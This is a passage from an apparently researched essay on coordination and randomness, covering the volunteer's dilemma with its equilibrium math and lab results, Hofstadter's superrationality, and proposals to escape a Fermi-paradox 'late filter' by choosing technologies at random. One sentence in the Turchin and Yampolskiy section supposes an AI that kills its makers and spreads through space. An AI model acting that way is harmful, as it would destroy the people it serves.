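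Hofstadter was also unimpressed by the people who entered once and congratulated themselves on cooperating. In his view, the real cooperators were those who had rolled the die, lost, and stayed out, and a few of them wrote to tell him they had done this.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied a game in which one person's help is enough. Each of N people decides whether to help without knowing what the others will do. If at least one helps, everyone gets a benefit b. Every helper bears the full cost c, which is less than b, and extra helpers don't increase the benefit. Each person would rather someone else helped, but would rather help than have nobody do it.

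Game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans from which no member would gain by departing alone. This game has N equilibria in which one particular person volunteers and the rest do not. It also has exactly one in which everybody follows the same plan. If each person volunteers with probability p, a member who volunteers gets b − c, and one who does not gets b unless all the others also hold back. She is willing to mix only if these are equal:

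b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1)]

(1 − p)^(N − 1) = c/b.

The chance that nobody volunteers is (1 − p)^N, which is therefore

(c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, this is 0.04 for two people, 0.134 for five and 0.167 for ten. It approaches 0.2 as the group grows.

Help becomes less likely as the number of potential helpers grows. For each member to be indifferent between helping and holding back, the chance that all the others hold back must equal c/b, whatever the size of the group. The group fails only if she holds back as well, and she is more likely to do so in a larger group.

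In equilibrium, each member also gets only b − c on average, the same as she would get by volunteering for certain, so she gains nothing from the presence of nine possible helpers.

A group that could bind itself to a common probability would choose a higher one. Each member's average payoff is

b[1 − (1 − p)^N] − cp,

and its slope is zero when (1 − p)^(N − 1) = c/(Nb). As Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing 'Cooperation' and 'Defection' in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, recounts, Diekmann called this plan "superrational", a word he took from Hofstadter. With the cost again at a fifth of the benefit, the two plans compare as follows:

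| Group size | Equilibrium: each volunteers | Equilibrium: nobody does | Best common plan: each volunteers | Best common plan: nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.134 | 0.55 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.167 | 0.35 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.197 | 0.061 | 0.002 |

In a group of ten, the better plan raises each member's average payoff from 0.8b to about 0.92b, but every member has an incentive to abandon it. If the other nine follow it, the chance that none of them volunteers is only 2 per cent, so a member who holds back gets 0.98b on average, compared with 0.8b for volunteering.

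### What people do in experiments

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested these predictions on 648 people in linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each person played once and knew the size of the group. The benefit was €10 and the cost was either €5 or €8. The table sets what they did beside the equilibrium and the best common plan, calculated from the formulas above:

| Cost and group size | Volunteered | Equilibrium | Best common plan | Groups with a volunteer | Equilibrium chance of one |
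|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5, 3 people | 31% | 29% | 59% | 22 of 33 | 65% |
| €5, 15 people | 20% | 5% | 22% | 6 of 6 | 52% |
| €5, 39 people | 23% | 2% | 11% | 1 of 1 | 51% |
| €5, 103 people | 21% | 0.7% | 5% | 1 of 1 | 50% |
| €8, 3 people | 20% | 11% | 48% | 13 of 32 | 28% |
| €8, 15 people | 11% | 2% | 19% | 6 of 6 | 21% |
| €8, 39 people | 23% | 0.6% | 10% | 1 of 1 | 20% |
| €8, 92 people | 18% | 0.2% | 5% | 1 of 1 | 20% |

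The small groups often failed, as the theory predicts, and most of them failed when the cost was higher. The larger groups did far better than they would have at equilibrium. In the groups of 15 with the higher cost, people earned over four times the equilibrium payoff.

Some of this was luck. If each of 15 people volunteers with probability 0.11, the group fails 17 per cent of the time, so six such groups would all succeed only about one time in three. There was also only one group of each of the largest sizes. But the volunteering rates come from dozens of separate decisions, and in large groups they are much higher than the equilibrium rate.

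The participants weren't following the best common plan either. They volunteered about half as often as the plan requires in groups of three, and about four times as often as it requires in the largest groups. In the group of 103, about 22 people paid €5 each when one payment would have been enough. People seem to respond less to group size than either theory predicts.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less in larger groups. Yet groups without a volunteer became rarer as size increased, which contradicts the equilibrium prediction. The researchers attribute this to people usually, but not always, choosing the more profitable option. In a large group, a small rate of unprofitable volunteering is enough to produce at least one volunteer. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), individuals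 in such experiments usually volunteer less as group size increases, but the group's chance of getting a volunteer typically doesn't fall.

John Darley and Bibb Latané found in experiments that people were less likely to report an emergency when they thought more bystanders were present. Kopányi-Peuker points out that each group contained only one real subject, and the rest were assistants. The experiments therefore measured how likely one person was to help, and could not measure how often nobody in a group of real bystanders would help.

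Outside the laboratory, group size may not affect volunteering at all. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate forum comments for hate speech. Each could then volunteer to rate another 30 comments, and if anyone in the team did so, every member received a bonus of €0.90. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, although about 93 per cent could recall its size. Workers were also more likely to volunteer if they expected someone else to, which is the opposite of what would maximise their own payoff. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that the workers didn't want to look selfish. When workers in a further experiment were told that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the bonus, team size did affect volunteering. In the teams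 of 300, about 150 people volunteered when one was enough, so these groups avoided failure but wasted a great deal of work.

### When one failure harms everyone

In other groups the danger is that somebody acts. Suppose that a hundred campers each light a fire in a dry forest, and each fire has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting out of control. If p is the risk from each of N members, the chance that at least one fire escapes is

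1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the campers would have to reduce the risk from each fire to about one in ten thousand.

Separate risks protected the birds in the nests, but they make the forest more likely to burn, because a single escaped fire is enough to burn it. If the hundred fires could only escape together, in a wind that came one day in a hundred, the chance of the forest burning would be 1 per cent.

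The same formula matters when people have to trust one another. Hofstadter describes a dilemma invented by his friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. If nobody pushes, each of the twenty gets $1,000. If anyone pushes, those who pushed get $100 each and the rest get nothing. Hofstadter would refrain without hesitation, and Wolf would push.

If each of the other nineteen pushes with probability p, refraining is worth $1,000(1 − p)^19 on average. That is $826 when p is 1 per cent, and it falls below the $100 from pushing when p passes about 11.4 per cent. So with twenty people, the payoffs don't support Hofstadter's fear that even the faintest doubt about the others will make each person doubt them more, until all of them push. With a thousand people, pushing becomes better at a p of less than a quarter of one per cent.

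Randomising doesn't help here. If each of the twenty players pushes with probability 0.114, none has a reason to change her plan, but at least one of them pushes 91 per cent of the time and each gets $100 on average. If they all refrained, each would get $1,000 and none would want to push.

### Why groups fail, and what can replace the dice

In the Platonia dilemma, rolling dice can fail because each person rolls independently, so two people may roll the winning face, or nobody may. *Entanglement in the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (2026) similarly points out that volunteers who all act with the same probability have equal expected payoffs, but it's still possible that nobody acts. Labels would solve this problem. If the twenty people were numbered, and all knew that number 1 should send, exactly one telegram would arrive.

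A label can be any difference that everyone notices. Diekmann's 1993 article *Cooperation in an asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game* considers groups whose members have different costs or benefits. The mixed equilibrium predicted behaviour badly, and predictions based on Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a choice that stands out to everyone, did better.

A fixed label is unfair, since number 1 always gets the billion or always has to volunteer. A shared signal can choose a different number each time. If a newspaper printed a random number from 1 to 20, and only the person with that number sent a telegram, each person would have a 5 per cent chance of winning, compared with less than 2 per cent using the dice. In the volunteer's dilemma, Raub shows that choosing one volunteer by a common lottery gives each member b − c/N on average. For a group of ten, with the cost c at a fifth of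 the benefit b, that is 0.98b. The person chosen has a reason to act because she knows that nobody else will.

Raub notes that the standard game doesn't allow a shared signal, because its players have to randomise separately. The signal also works only if the players have labels. If twenty people read the number 7 in the newspaper but have no numbers of their own, they are no better off.

People who meet repeatedly can take turns. Kloosterman and Mago (2023) found in *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* that turn-taking was the most common pattern when players had equal costs. When one player, chosen at random each round, had a higher cost, the player with the lower cost was more likely to volunteer, but they did not coordinate perfectly. Turn-taking also doesn't settle who goes first, and anyone who would rather volunteer later has a reason to argue about it.

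Communication can partly replace a label. In the experiments in *More than words* (Feldhaus and Stauf, 2015), one player could tell the other whether she intended to volunteer. Her message was not binding, but it affected what both players did and made the outcome more efficient. Letting people watch and wait is less reliable. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for someone to volunteer. About 16 per cent of the groups failed, and in two thirds of the successful ones the volunteer acted at the last moment.

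Larger groups of volunteers also fail because each member has less incentive to contribute, even when no effort is duplicated. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) studies a version in which people volunteer anonymously and only one of the volunteers has to do the job. In the equilibrium where everyone follows the same plan, the chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the size of the group. A label that marks whose turn it is helps here too, because that person can't expect anyone else to act for her.

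A group might instead agree that everyone will volunteer with the higher, superrational probability. Raub explains that such an agreement is hard to enforce because the others can see whether a member volunteered, but not the probability with which she decided. Someone who never volunteers can therefore claim for some time to have been lucky. A forecaster like Moriarty, by contrast, knows the probability someone will use but not the choice that will result.

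Some groups benefit from being larger, even in theory. In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) suppose that the burden of volunteering differs from person to person and that each person knows only her own. A larger group is then more likely to include someone for whom the burden is small. They show that average welfare always rises with group size, although the chance of success may not. In *Organizing for Collective Action* (2024), they consider tasks that require a certain fraction of the members to take part. In a large group, a simple organisation that relies on volunteers does almost as well as the best such scheme, but even the best scheme sometimes fails. As the group grows, its chance of success approaches either one or zero.

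Labels and signals help with accumulating risk only if they reduce the number of risks taken. The campers could lower the danger to 1 per cent a night by sharing one fire or taking turns lighting it, but better dice would not lower it.

Finally, the members' draws may be correlated without their knowing it. Suppose that the twenty thinkers use computer programs to make their random choices, and the programs all start from the same number and so produce the same sequence. Either all twenty send a telegram or nobody does, and the chance of exactly one falls from 0.377 to zero. If ten people in the volunteer's dilemma made the same mistake while following their equilibrium plan, nobody would volunteer 84 per cent of the time, instead of 17 per cent. Each person's record would look random, so the group could find the fault only by comparing records. To avoid it, each member needs a separate source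 of chance, such as a real die.

Choosing a number "at random" in one's head is not a safe substitute. In Hofstadter's lottery, 49 people claimed ten entries and 61 claimed a hundred, while one claimed eight, one claimed nine and nobody claimed six. Even among the readers who wanted an absurdly large number, 14 independently chose a googolplex.

### Are similar people's choices linked?

Before he announced the lottery, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect). He would pair each person's choice with that of each of the other nineteen. Two people who chose C would each get $3 from their pairing, and two who chose D would each get $1. If one chose C and the other D, the cooperator would get nothing and the defector would get $5. Everyone would therefore get $57 if all chose C and $19 if all chose D, but whatever the others did, each person would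 get more by choosing D.

Hofstadter argued that they should all choose C. If reason settles the question, it must settle it the same way for everyone, just as two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the country will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. A rational player can therefore rule out the mixed outcomes and choose between $57 and $19. Her choice tells her what the others will probably choose, even though it doesn't cause their choices. Similarly, a child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 now thinks the other child probably wrote 39 too, though her correction didn't change what the other child wrote. Hofstadter calls people who reason this way, and who expect the others to do so too, *superrational*. Functional decision theory later gave a similar argument a more formal basis.

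Fourteen of the friends defected and received $43 each, and the six who cooperated received $15 each. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice, but concluded that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted that six or seven people would cooperate. He still defected, because defecting pays more against any fixed number of cooperators.

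Buresh's reasoning shows where the disagreement lies. He accepted that his own inclinations were evidence about other people's, but he did not treat his final decision as further evidence. For an evidential decision theorist, what matters is how strong that further evidence is. If each of the others has a probability r of choosing as she does, whichever option she takes, then

V(C) = 19 × 3r = 57r

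V(D) = 19 × [r + 5(1 − r)] = 95 − 76r

so she should cooperate if r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A causal decision theorist defects whatever r is.

Hofstadter's argument makes r equal to one by assuming that everyone is perfectly rational and knows that the others are. His own experiment suggests that this was untrue of his friends. Some cooperated for other reasons. Charles Brenner, for example, didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. The argument seems sound for exact copies who know that they are copies, at least if one accepts that choices can be linked without causing each other. But an ordinary person who assumes that the others will reason as she does may be mistaken.

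In the Platonia dilemma, such a mistake does even more harm. A superrational player who loses her roll stays silent because, if she were willing to ignore her die, the other nineteen would be too, and twenty telegrams would arrive. Their plans are linked even though their dice land differently. But suppose that each of the twenty has a 10 per cent chance of being someone who will send a telegram regardless. The chance that the group includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. Even if all the others obey their dice, the chance that exactly one telegram arrives falls from 38 to 15 per cent, and any winner will probably be someone who would have sent a telegram regardless.

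## Could civilisations escape a common extinction by acting at random?

The twenty thinkers in the Platonia dilemma can't confer, so each has to guess how the others will reason. Civilisations on distant planets, if there are any, are in a similar position, and some writers think this could kill them. Each civilisation might make the choice that seems most sensible, die out as a result, and leave no warning for the next, which then makes the same choice. If so, a civilisation might do better to decide part of its future at random.

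### The silent sky

The idea starts from the *Fermi paradox*. In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, and a civilisation that arose long before ours would have had time to settle them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) report in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that most estimates of the time needed are around ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Yet we have had no visitors, and when the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Where are they*, nearly fifty years of searching had found no signals either.

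In *Two Types of Future Filters*, the economist Robin Hanson defines the *Great Filter* as the sum of all the obstacles between simple dead matter and an expanding, visible civilisation. Verendel and Häggström (2017), in *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity*, express the same idea as a product, Npq. N is the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, p is the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation at our present level, and q is the chance that a civilisation at our level goes on to become visible across the universe. An empty sky suggests that Npq is not very large, and since N is huge, pq must then be tiny.

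If p is tiny, the filter is early, and we have already passed most of it. If q is tiny, the filter is late, and we will probably fail, as nearly every other civilisation at our level has. This is why Bostrom hopes that we find no life elsewhere. Life on another planet would suggest that p is not so small, which would leave a tiny q as the explanation for why we have heard from no other civilisations.

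### When adopting a plan is bad news

A late filter would have to be very thorough. If a hundred civilisations reached our level and 99 of them died, the remaining one could still have filled the galaxy. Shulman (2012), in *Future Filter Fatalism*, compares this to Death in Damascus. If almost all civilisations like ours fail, they almost never adopt a plan that works. So if we adopt some plan S to avoid the filter, our adopting it is strong evidence that it will fail.

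This evidence could be strong. Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand survives and one in ten adopts S. Even if every survivor adopted S, only one in a hundred of the civilisations that adopted it survived. For S to give an even chance of survival at the same overall survival rate, no more than one civilisation in five hundred can have adopted it. Shulman therefore says that we would need to be very confident that we were highly unusual in adopting S or an equally good plan. We might have this confidence if a bizarre fluke had made S possible, but we can't get it from knowing about the Great Filter, because other civilisations would presumably know about it too.

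Shulman also allows that a plan may improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail. His argument applies to every plan that a typical civilisation might adopt, including doing nothing, so it lowers our expectations of all of them without showing which is best. If S raises our chance of survival from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, we should adopt it, even though we would still be very likely to fail.

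Miller and Felton (2017) argue in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management* that, other things being equal, the more likely it is that an earlier civilisation tried a plan and failed, the less likely the plan is to work for us. Earlier civilisations would almost certainly have tried the plans that cost little, had few side effects and seemed likely to succeed. Since we see no sign of these civilisations, we should lean away from such "low hanging fruit" and towards plans that look worse at first sight.

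The blog post *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020) summarises a lecture in which Miller, an economist, compared us to someone about to climb a mountain who believes that everyone who tried it before has died. The post's author suggests a more cheerful ending, in which the climber nears the summit and finds that many people have come down the other side and built villages there. Members of the audience doubted that we know the sky is empty, since we couldn't detect a twin of Earth even at the nearest star. Miller answered that "the galaxy is older than it is big", so even a few earlier civilisations could have settled it by now.

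Avoiding the obvious plans may not help, because anyone who thinks about the silence for long enough can work out that they should avoid them. If our predecessors reasoned this way, they may all have switched to the same second choice and died of that instead.

Miller and Felton also suggest looking for knowledge that earlier civilisations could not have had, which avoids this difficulty. For example, if the universe had not expanded enough a billion years ago for anyone to detect dark energy, a plan based on dark energy would be new. They also propose that astronomers look for planets destroyed by physics experiments, which would tell us something about what our predecessors did.

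### Giving up technologies by lot

Turchin and Yampolskiy's *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox* proposes using chance instead. In their version of the problem, our being a typical civilisation takes the place of Death's ability to predict us. If a late filter has killed every civilisation before us, they all made some fatal mistake, and if we are typical, we will make it too. We don't know what the mistake is. It might be experimenting with particle colliders, or something that looks cautious, such as refusing to build artificial intelligence when nothing else could control the dangers of synthetic biology. Our predecessors probably settled on the same rational plan that we would.

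To break the pattern, we could use a random device to decide which technologies to develop and which to abandon. Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest giving up one or more of nanotechnology, high-energy physics and synthetic biology, in case each is harmless without the others. We could also choose at random how fast to develop, whether to concentrate on settling space or on uploading minds, and whether to organise the effort under democracy or totalitarianism. Turchin and Yampolskiy leave artificial intelligence off the list of technologies to abandon, partly because it might solve the other problems. They also think it is unlikely to be the filter, because an AI that had killed its makers could still spread visibly through space.

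Turchin and Yampolskiy then ask how much randomness we need. Suppose that a hundred civilisations reached our level. If randomising saved one in ten of them, we would expect to see ten survivors. There would be no Fermi paradox, and nobody would have a reason to randomise. So they conclude that the strategy makes sense only if it gives a survival chance of about one in N, where N is the number of dead predecessors. Seven binary choices give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, enough for a hundred predecessors. If only one combination is safe, a civilisation that tosses a coin for each choice has a 1/128 chance of surviving.

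This plan may defeat itself. If almost every civilisation notices the silence and starts giving up useful technologies at random, most of them may die because they gave up something they needed, and the response to the filter would itself be the filter. Turchin and Yampolskiy therefore propose a "meta-random" strategy, which adds a coin toss before the others. On heads, the civilisation goes on to randomise, and on tails, it follows the plan that looks best and changes nothing.

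The proposal assumes that humanity can coordinate globally, which they admit we are far from achieving. Without coordination, different groups would do different things, and sooner or later some group would try each option. One group's use of a fatal technology could kill everyone. They also propose making the choice once, with a quantum device, so that interested parties couldn't influence it.

Coordination may not be safe either. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson imagines a world government that stops anyone from settling other stars because it fears the colonists would escape its control and outgrow it. He is about as worried about too much coordination as about too little. A government powerful enough to make the whole world permanently abandon a technology might also be powerful enough to prevent interstellar settlement.

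Turchin and Yampolskiy call their method "our last resort, a plan D", for when other plans have failed or can go no further. Those plans include safe AI, refuges for survivors and a store of data on the Moon.

### A trap that stays where it is

Death goes wherever he predicts the traveller will be, so whichever city she chooses for herself is the wrong one. A fatal technology, by contrast, is equally dangerous whatever anyone predicts. If colliders destroy planets, a civilisation that gives them up for a silly reason is as safe from them as one that gives them up for a good reason. In this respect, the late filter is closer to the story of Solomon's scribes, in which the fatal place is always Luz.

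Suppose that either colliders or synthetic biology is fatal, but not both, and that a civilisation can give up only one. If we found ruins which showed that all our predecessors had kept their colliders and died, we should give up ours, and we wouldn't need to choose at random. The traveller in Damascus can't learn anything so useful from the deaths of earlier travellers, because Death will predict how she responds to what she learns.

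The cases look alike because we have no ruins to study, so our best evidence about what our predecessors chose is what we are inclined to choose ourselves. If we lean towards keeping colliders, they probably kept theirs, so colliders look dangerous and we start to lean towards giving them up. But if our predecessors reasoned in the same way, they leaned that way too, which makes colliders look safer. Like the traveller, we can keep changing our minds about where the danger is as we revise our view of what we will choose, even though the danger itself stays in one place.

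Tossing a coin would break the link between our choice and theirs. On the evidential calculation, either technology looks almost certainly fatal given that we have chosen it, while the coin has an even chance of picking the safe one. On the causal calculation, the coin is never better than the better technology, by the averaging argument.

Even on the evidential view, Shulman's argument applies to randomising as much as to any other plan. If typical civilisations notice the silence and conclude that they should toss a coin, our predecessors did so. About half of them should have survived, and we should be able to see them. If typical civilisations don't randomise, we may have found something new. But then we are relying on being unusual, and a civilisation confident of that can simply pick the best of the plans that others would have overlooked.

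The strength of this objection depends on how often randomising would work. If each of a hundred predecessors had an independent chance s of surviving, the chance that none did is (1 − s)¹⁰⁰:

| Each civilisation's chance of surviving | Expected survivors | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1/128 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If a hundred civilisations have tried a plan, silence practically rules out a success rate of one in ten but is only weak evidence against a rate of one in a hundred. Someone who initially considered every value of s from 0 to 1 equally likely would put the next civilisation's chance at 1/102 after seeing a hundred failures. So Turchin and Yampolskiy's figure of about one per cent is a reasonable estimate for a plan that a hundred civilisations have tried.

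There is no such limit for an untried plan. If none of our predecessors randomised, their deaths are no evidence of how well randomising works. Its success depends on how many combinations are safe, which the number of coin tosses doesn't determine. Suppose the seven choices are whether to keep each of seven technologies, and exactly one is fatal. Half of the 128 combinations leave it out, so tossing coins would save half of the civilisations that tried it. If every combination were fatal, it would save none.

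Turchin and Yampolskiy say that a civilisation might accept such a gamble because it replaces an unknowable chance of survival with a small but fixed one. But the coins fix only the chance of getting each combination, so the chance of surviving remains unknown unless we already know that exactly one combination is safe.

If we do know that one of the 128 combinations is safe, but have no idea which, tossing coins doesn't improve our own chances, because any combination we picked deliberately would also have a 1/128 chance of being the safe one. Random choice helps the population, as it does with the nesting birds, by making it more likely that at least one civilisation survives. With a hundred civilisations, that chance would be 1/128, or 0.8 per cent, if they all picked the same combination, and 54 per cent if they all tossed coins.

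Paul Almond, a reader of Turchin and Yampolskiy's draft, suggested using the similarity between civilisations instead of breaking it. We could commit to staying invisible to other civilisations unless we learned that there was no late filter. If civilisations like ours decide as we do, they are hiding too, which would explain the silence without anyone having died out. Turchin and Yampolskiy consider this a correct use of a theory close to functional decision theory. The policy would let us draw a less alarming conclusion from the silence, but it wouldn't make us safer from dangerous technology. If colliders destroy planets, they will also destroy the planets of civilisations that hide.

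### What the first coin does

The first coin is also open to the averaging argument. If a civilisation survives with probability s₁ when it follows the ordinary plan and s₂ when it randomises, the first coin gives it

(s₁ + s₂)/2,

which can't exceed the larger of the two. If the ordinary plan saves one civilisation in a thousand and randomising saves one in 128, the first coin saves about one in 227. A civilisation that knew these figures should skip the first coin and randomise.

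A civilisation may not know whether randomising would save it. Suppose that either randomising saves everyone who tries it and the ordinary plan kills everyone who follows it, or the reverse, and that both possibilities are equally likely. If all civilisations follow the same plan, there is an even chance that they all die. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to randomise, about half of them survive in either case. Each civilisation's own chance of survival is one half with or without this coin, so the coin only protects the population against a shared mistake.

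But if many of our predecessors had tossed the first coin in such a world, we would see the half who survived. The earlier draft of the paper, a LessWrong post also called *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, points out that universal randomising can't explain the silence if civilisations use a first coin, because at least half of them will never randomise. That is correct, but then something else must have killed the half who followed the ordinary plan, so anyone who gets tails returns to a plan that has apparently failed every time.

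### Two students and one question

In the comments on the draft, Vladimir Slepnev compared the problem to an exam. The only question is which fruit the examiner is thinking of. You are the second student to take the exam, and you know that the first was as clever as you and failed. The first student probably said "apple", so you should name a different fruit rather than pick one at random. If N students failed before you, you should avoid the N most likely answers.

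Slepnev then decided that randomising makes no sense at all. If the students know how many came before them, the best answer is the next most likely fruit. If they are unsure, some fruit still has the highest expected value, and by the averaging argument no mixture can do better.

He soon took it back, having noticed a case in which the students don't know their positions. You are equally likely to be first or second, and you learn only that *if* you are second, the first student failed. He said that *updateless decision theory* recommends randomising here. This theory is a relative of functional decision theory in which you follow the plan that would have looked best before you learned anything about your own situation.

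Some numbers show why he changed his mind. Suppose that the examiner is thinking of an apple with probability 0.6 and a pear with probability 0.4, and that the second student sits the exam only if the first fails. If both students would always say "apple", somebody passes with probability 0.6, because the second can only repeat the first one's mistake. Now let each say "apple" with probability x, using a separate chance device. If the answer is "apple", both fail with probability (1 − x)², and if it is "pear", both fail with probability x². The chance that somebody passes is therefore

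1 − 0.6(1 − x)² − 0.4x².

Its slope is 1.2(1 − x) − 0.8x, which is zero when x = 0.6. The chance that somebody passes is then 0.76.

The averaging argument fails here because x appears twice, once for each student. If a student changes only her own answer, she gets an average of the two fruits' values, but changing a plan that both students share also changes the other's answer, whether past or future. The formula is the same as for two parents who choose separately between the valley and the plateau, and the best plan again matches the probabilities.

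A student who cares only about passing herself has a reason to depart from the 60/40 mixture when the other student follows it. If she is second, the two fruits are equally good for her, because the first student's failure has made "pear" as likely as "apple". If she is first, "apple" is better. Since she may be first, she should always say "apple". Two such students will both be content with their plans only if each says "apple" with probability 0.8, which gives a 0.72 probability that somebody passes. So even in the exam, the students will keep to the best common plan only if they care whether anyone passes or treat their choices as linked, as Hofstadter's superrational players do.

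The students would do much better if they knew their positions. The first could say "apple" and the second "pear", and one of them would be sure to pass. Like the numbered thinkers in the Platonia dilemma, they would have labels and wouldn't need to flip a coin.

Turchin replied that civilisations can't exchange information, so they don't know their place in the order. If each thinks that about a hundred came before it, and therefore tries the hundred-and-first plan on the list, they will all try the same plan and fail. He therefore thinks they need some randomness. He adds that an external counter, such as the age of the universe, might be better than randomising if civilisations could use it to choose between plans. They would not have to know exactly how many came before them, because any rule that linked the age of the universe to a choice of plan would lead civilisations that arose at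 different times to choose differently. But they would have to adopt such a rule without ever discussing it.

The exam also differs from the real problem in that the students know one of the two answers is right, while a civilisation can't be sure that any of its options is safe. The number of predecessors matters too. If a hundred students sat this exam in turn and each said "apple" with probability 0.9, the chance that they would all fail would be less than one in 30,000. So if we learned that nobody had passed, we should suspect that the students hadn't chosen at random, that neither answer was right, or that nobody had sat the exam.

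### Whether there were any predecessors

Sandberg and colleagues think that there may have been no other civilisations, and that we should not be surprised to see no sign of any. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. They use a single best guess for each factor, which Sandberg and colleagues argue treats very uncertain figures as if they were known.

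They give a simplified example with nine factors, each of which could be anything between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance of a civilisation at any one star is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would expect a hundred civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty more than 21 per cent of the time, because sometimes several factors are low and their product is tiny.

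Scott Alexander makes the same point more simply in *SSC Journal Club*. If God tossed a coin and made ten billion civilisations on heads and none but ours on tails, the average number of others would be five billion. Seeing no others would not be a paradox, because it would mean that the coin had landed tails.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues got a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy when they recombined other researchers' published estimates for each factor. Using their own ranges, they got 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Taking the silence into account raises the 52 per cent to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, and the 38 per cent to between 39 and 85 per cent. The high values come from the absence of settlers, and the low ones from the failure to find radio signals from nearby stars.

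They also conclude that the filter is probably behind us, because we are much less certain about how easily life begins than about how long civilisations last. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose there are ten billion habitable planets. The chance p that one of them produces a civilisation like ours might be 1, 1/10, 1/100 and so on down to 10⁻⁹⁹, with every value equally likely. The chance q that such a civilisation becomes visible might be anything from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, in the same steps. If we rule out every combination that would lead us to expect more than one visible civilisation, 748 of the 800 combinations remain. The probability that q is 1, which would mean there is no late filter, falls only from 12.5 to 12 per cent, so the silence is almost no evidence about our future.

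But if p could be no lower than one in ten thousand, only three combinations would remain, and q would be one in a million or less in all of them. Sandberg and colleagues accept this kind of exception. Their conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early factors to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that had begun independently on Mars could narrow it a lot.

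A commenter on Alexander's post raised a more basic objection. If some possible universes contain many civilisations and others only one, most observers live in the crowded ones, so perhaps we should expect to be in a crowded one too. Turchin and Yampolskiy also appeal to this idea. In the example with 800 combinations, if we also weight each remaining combination by the number of civilisations like ours it would produce, the probability that q has its lowest value, one in ten million, rises to 90 per cent. By this reasoning, an empty sky is very bad news, because the universe probably produced many civilisations like ours and nearly all of them failed.

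Philosophers disagree about whether to give hypotheses extra weight for containing more observers, and the case for a late filter depends heavily on the answer. Better biology might help, but the main evidence, life's early appearance on Earth, is hard to interpret. It might suggest that life begins easily, but according to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), how strongly it does so is still debated. One earlier analysis that spread its initial probabilities evenly over many orders of magnitude found only weak evidence that life begins at higher rates, and moderately low rates remained possible.

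Another objection is that the factors in the Drake equation may not be independent. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible links between them, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts that sterilise whole regions, and found that neither made much difference. In a blog post also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg summarises the result as "the stars are not foretelling our doom". He adds that a filter in the past doesn't make us safe. But our failure to see other civilisations gives us little reason to think that they all destroy themselves.

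A newer model makes the lack of signals less surprising in a different way. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, calculate the chance that a signal from another civilisation has reached us in the 65 years or so that we have been able to detect one. They assume that signals fade beyond a certain distance, and consider hundreds of light years a generous limit. Even with many habitable planets, the median chance of contact across their scenarios was below 42 per cent. It was below 6 per cent if life usually takes about 4.5 billion years to reach our stage, as it did on Earth. But the model covers only signals, so it doesn't explain why nobody has settled the galaxy, the observation that Miller relies on and that changes Sandberg and colleagues' figures most.

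Turchin and Yampolskiy accept that randomising makes sense only if we are sure that the other explanations of the silence are false. How sure we would have to be depends on how much randomising would lower our chance of surviving if there is no late filter. Suppose the most sensible plan gives us a 90 per cent chance of surviving if there is no late filter and a 0.1 per cent chance if there is. Giving up technologies at random might cut the first figure to 50 per cent, because we might lose something we need, and raise the second to 1/128. Randomising would then be better only if we were more than 98 per cent confident that there is a late filter. If it lowered the first figure by only one percentage point, 60 per cent confidence would be enough. Even 60 per cent is hard to justify while the estimate depends so much on how we count observers.
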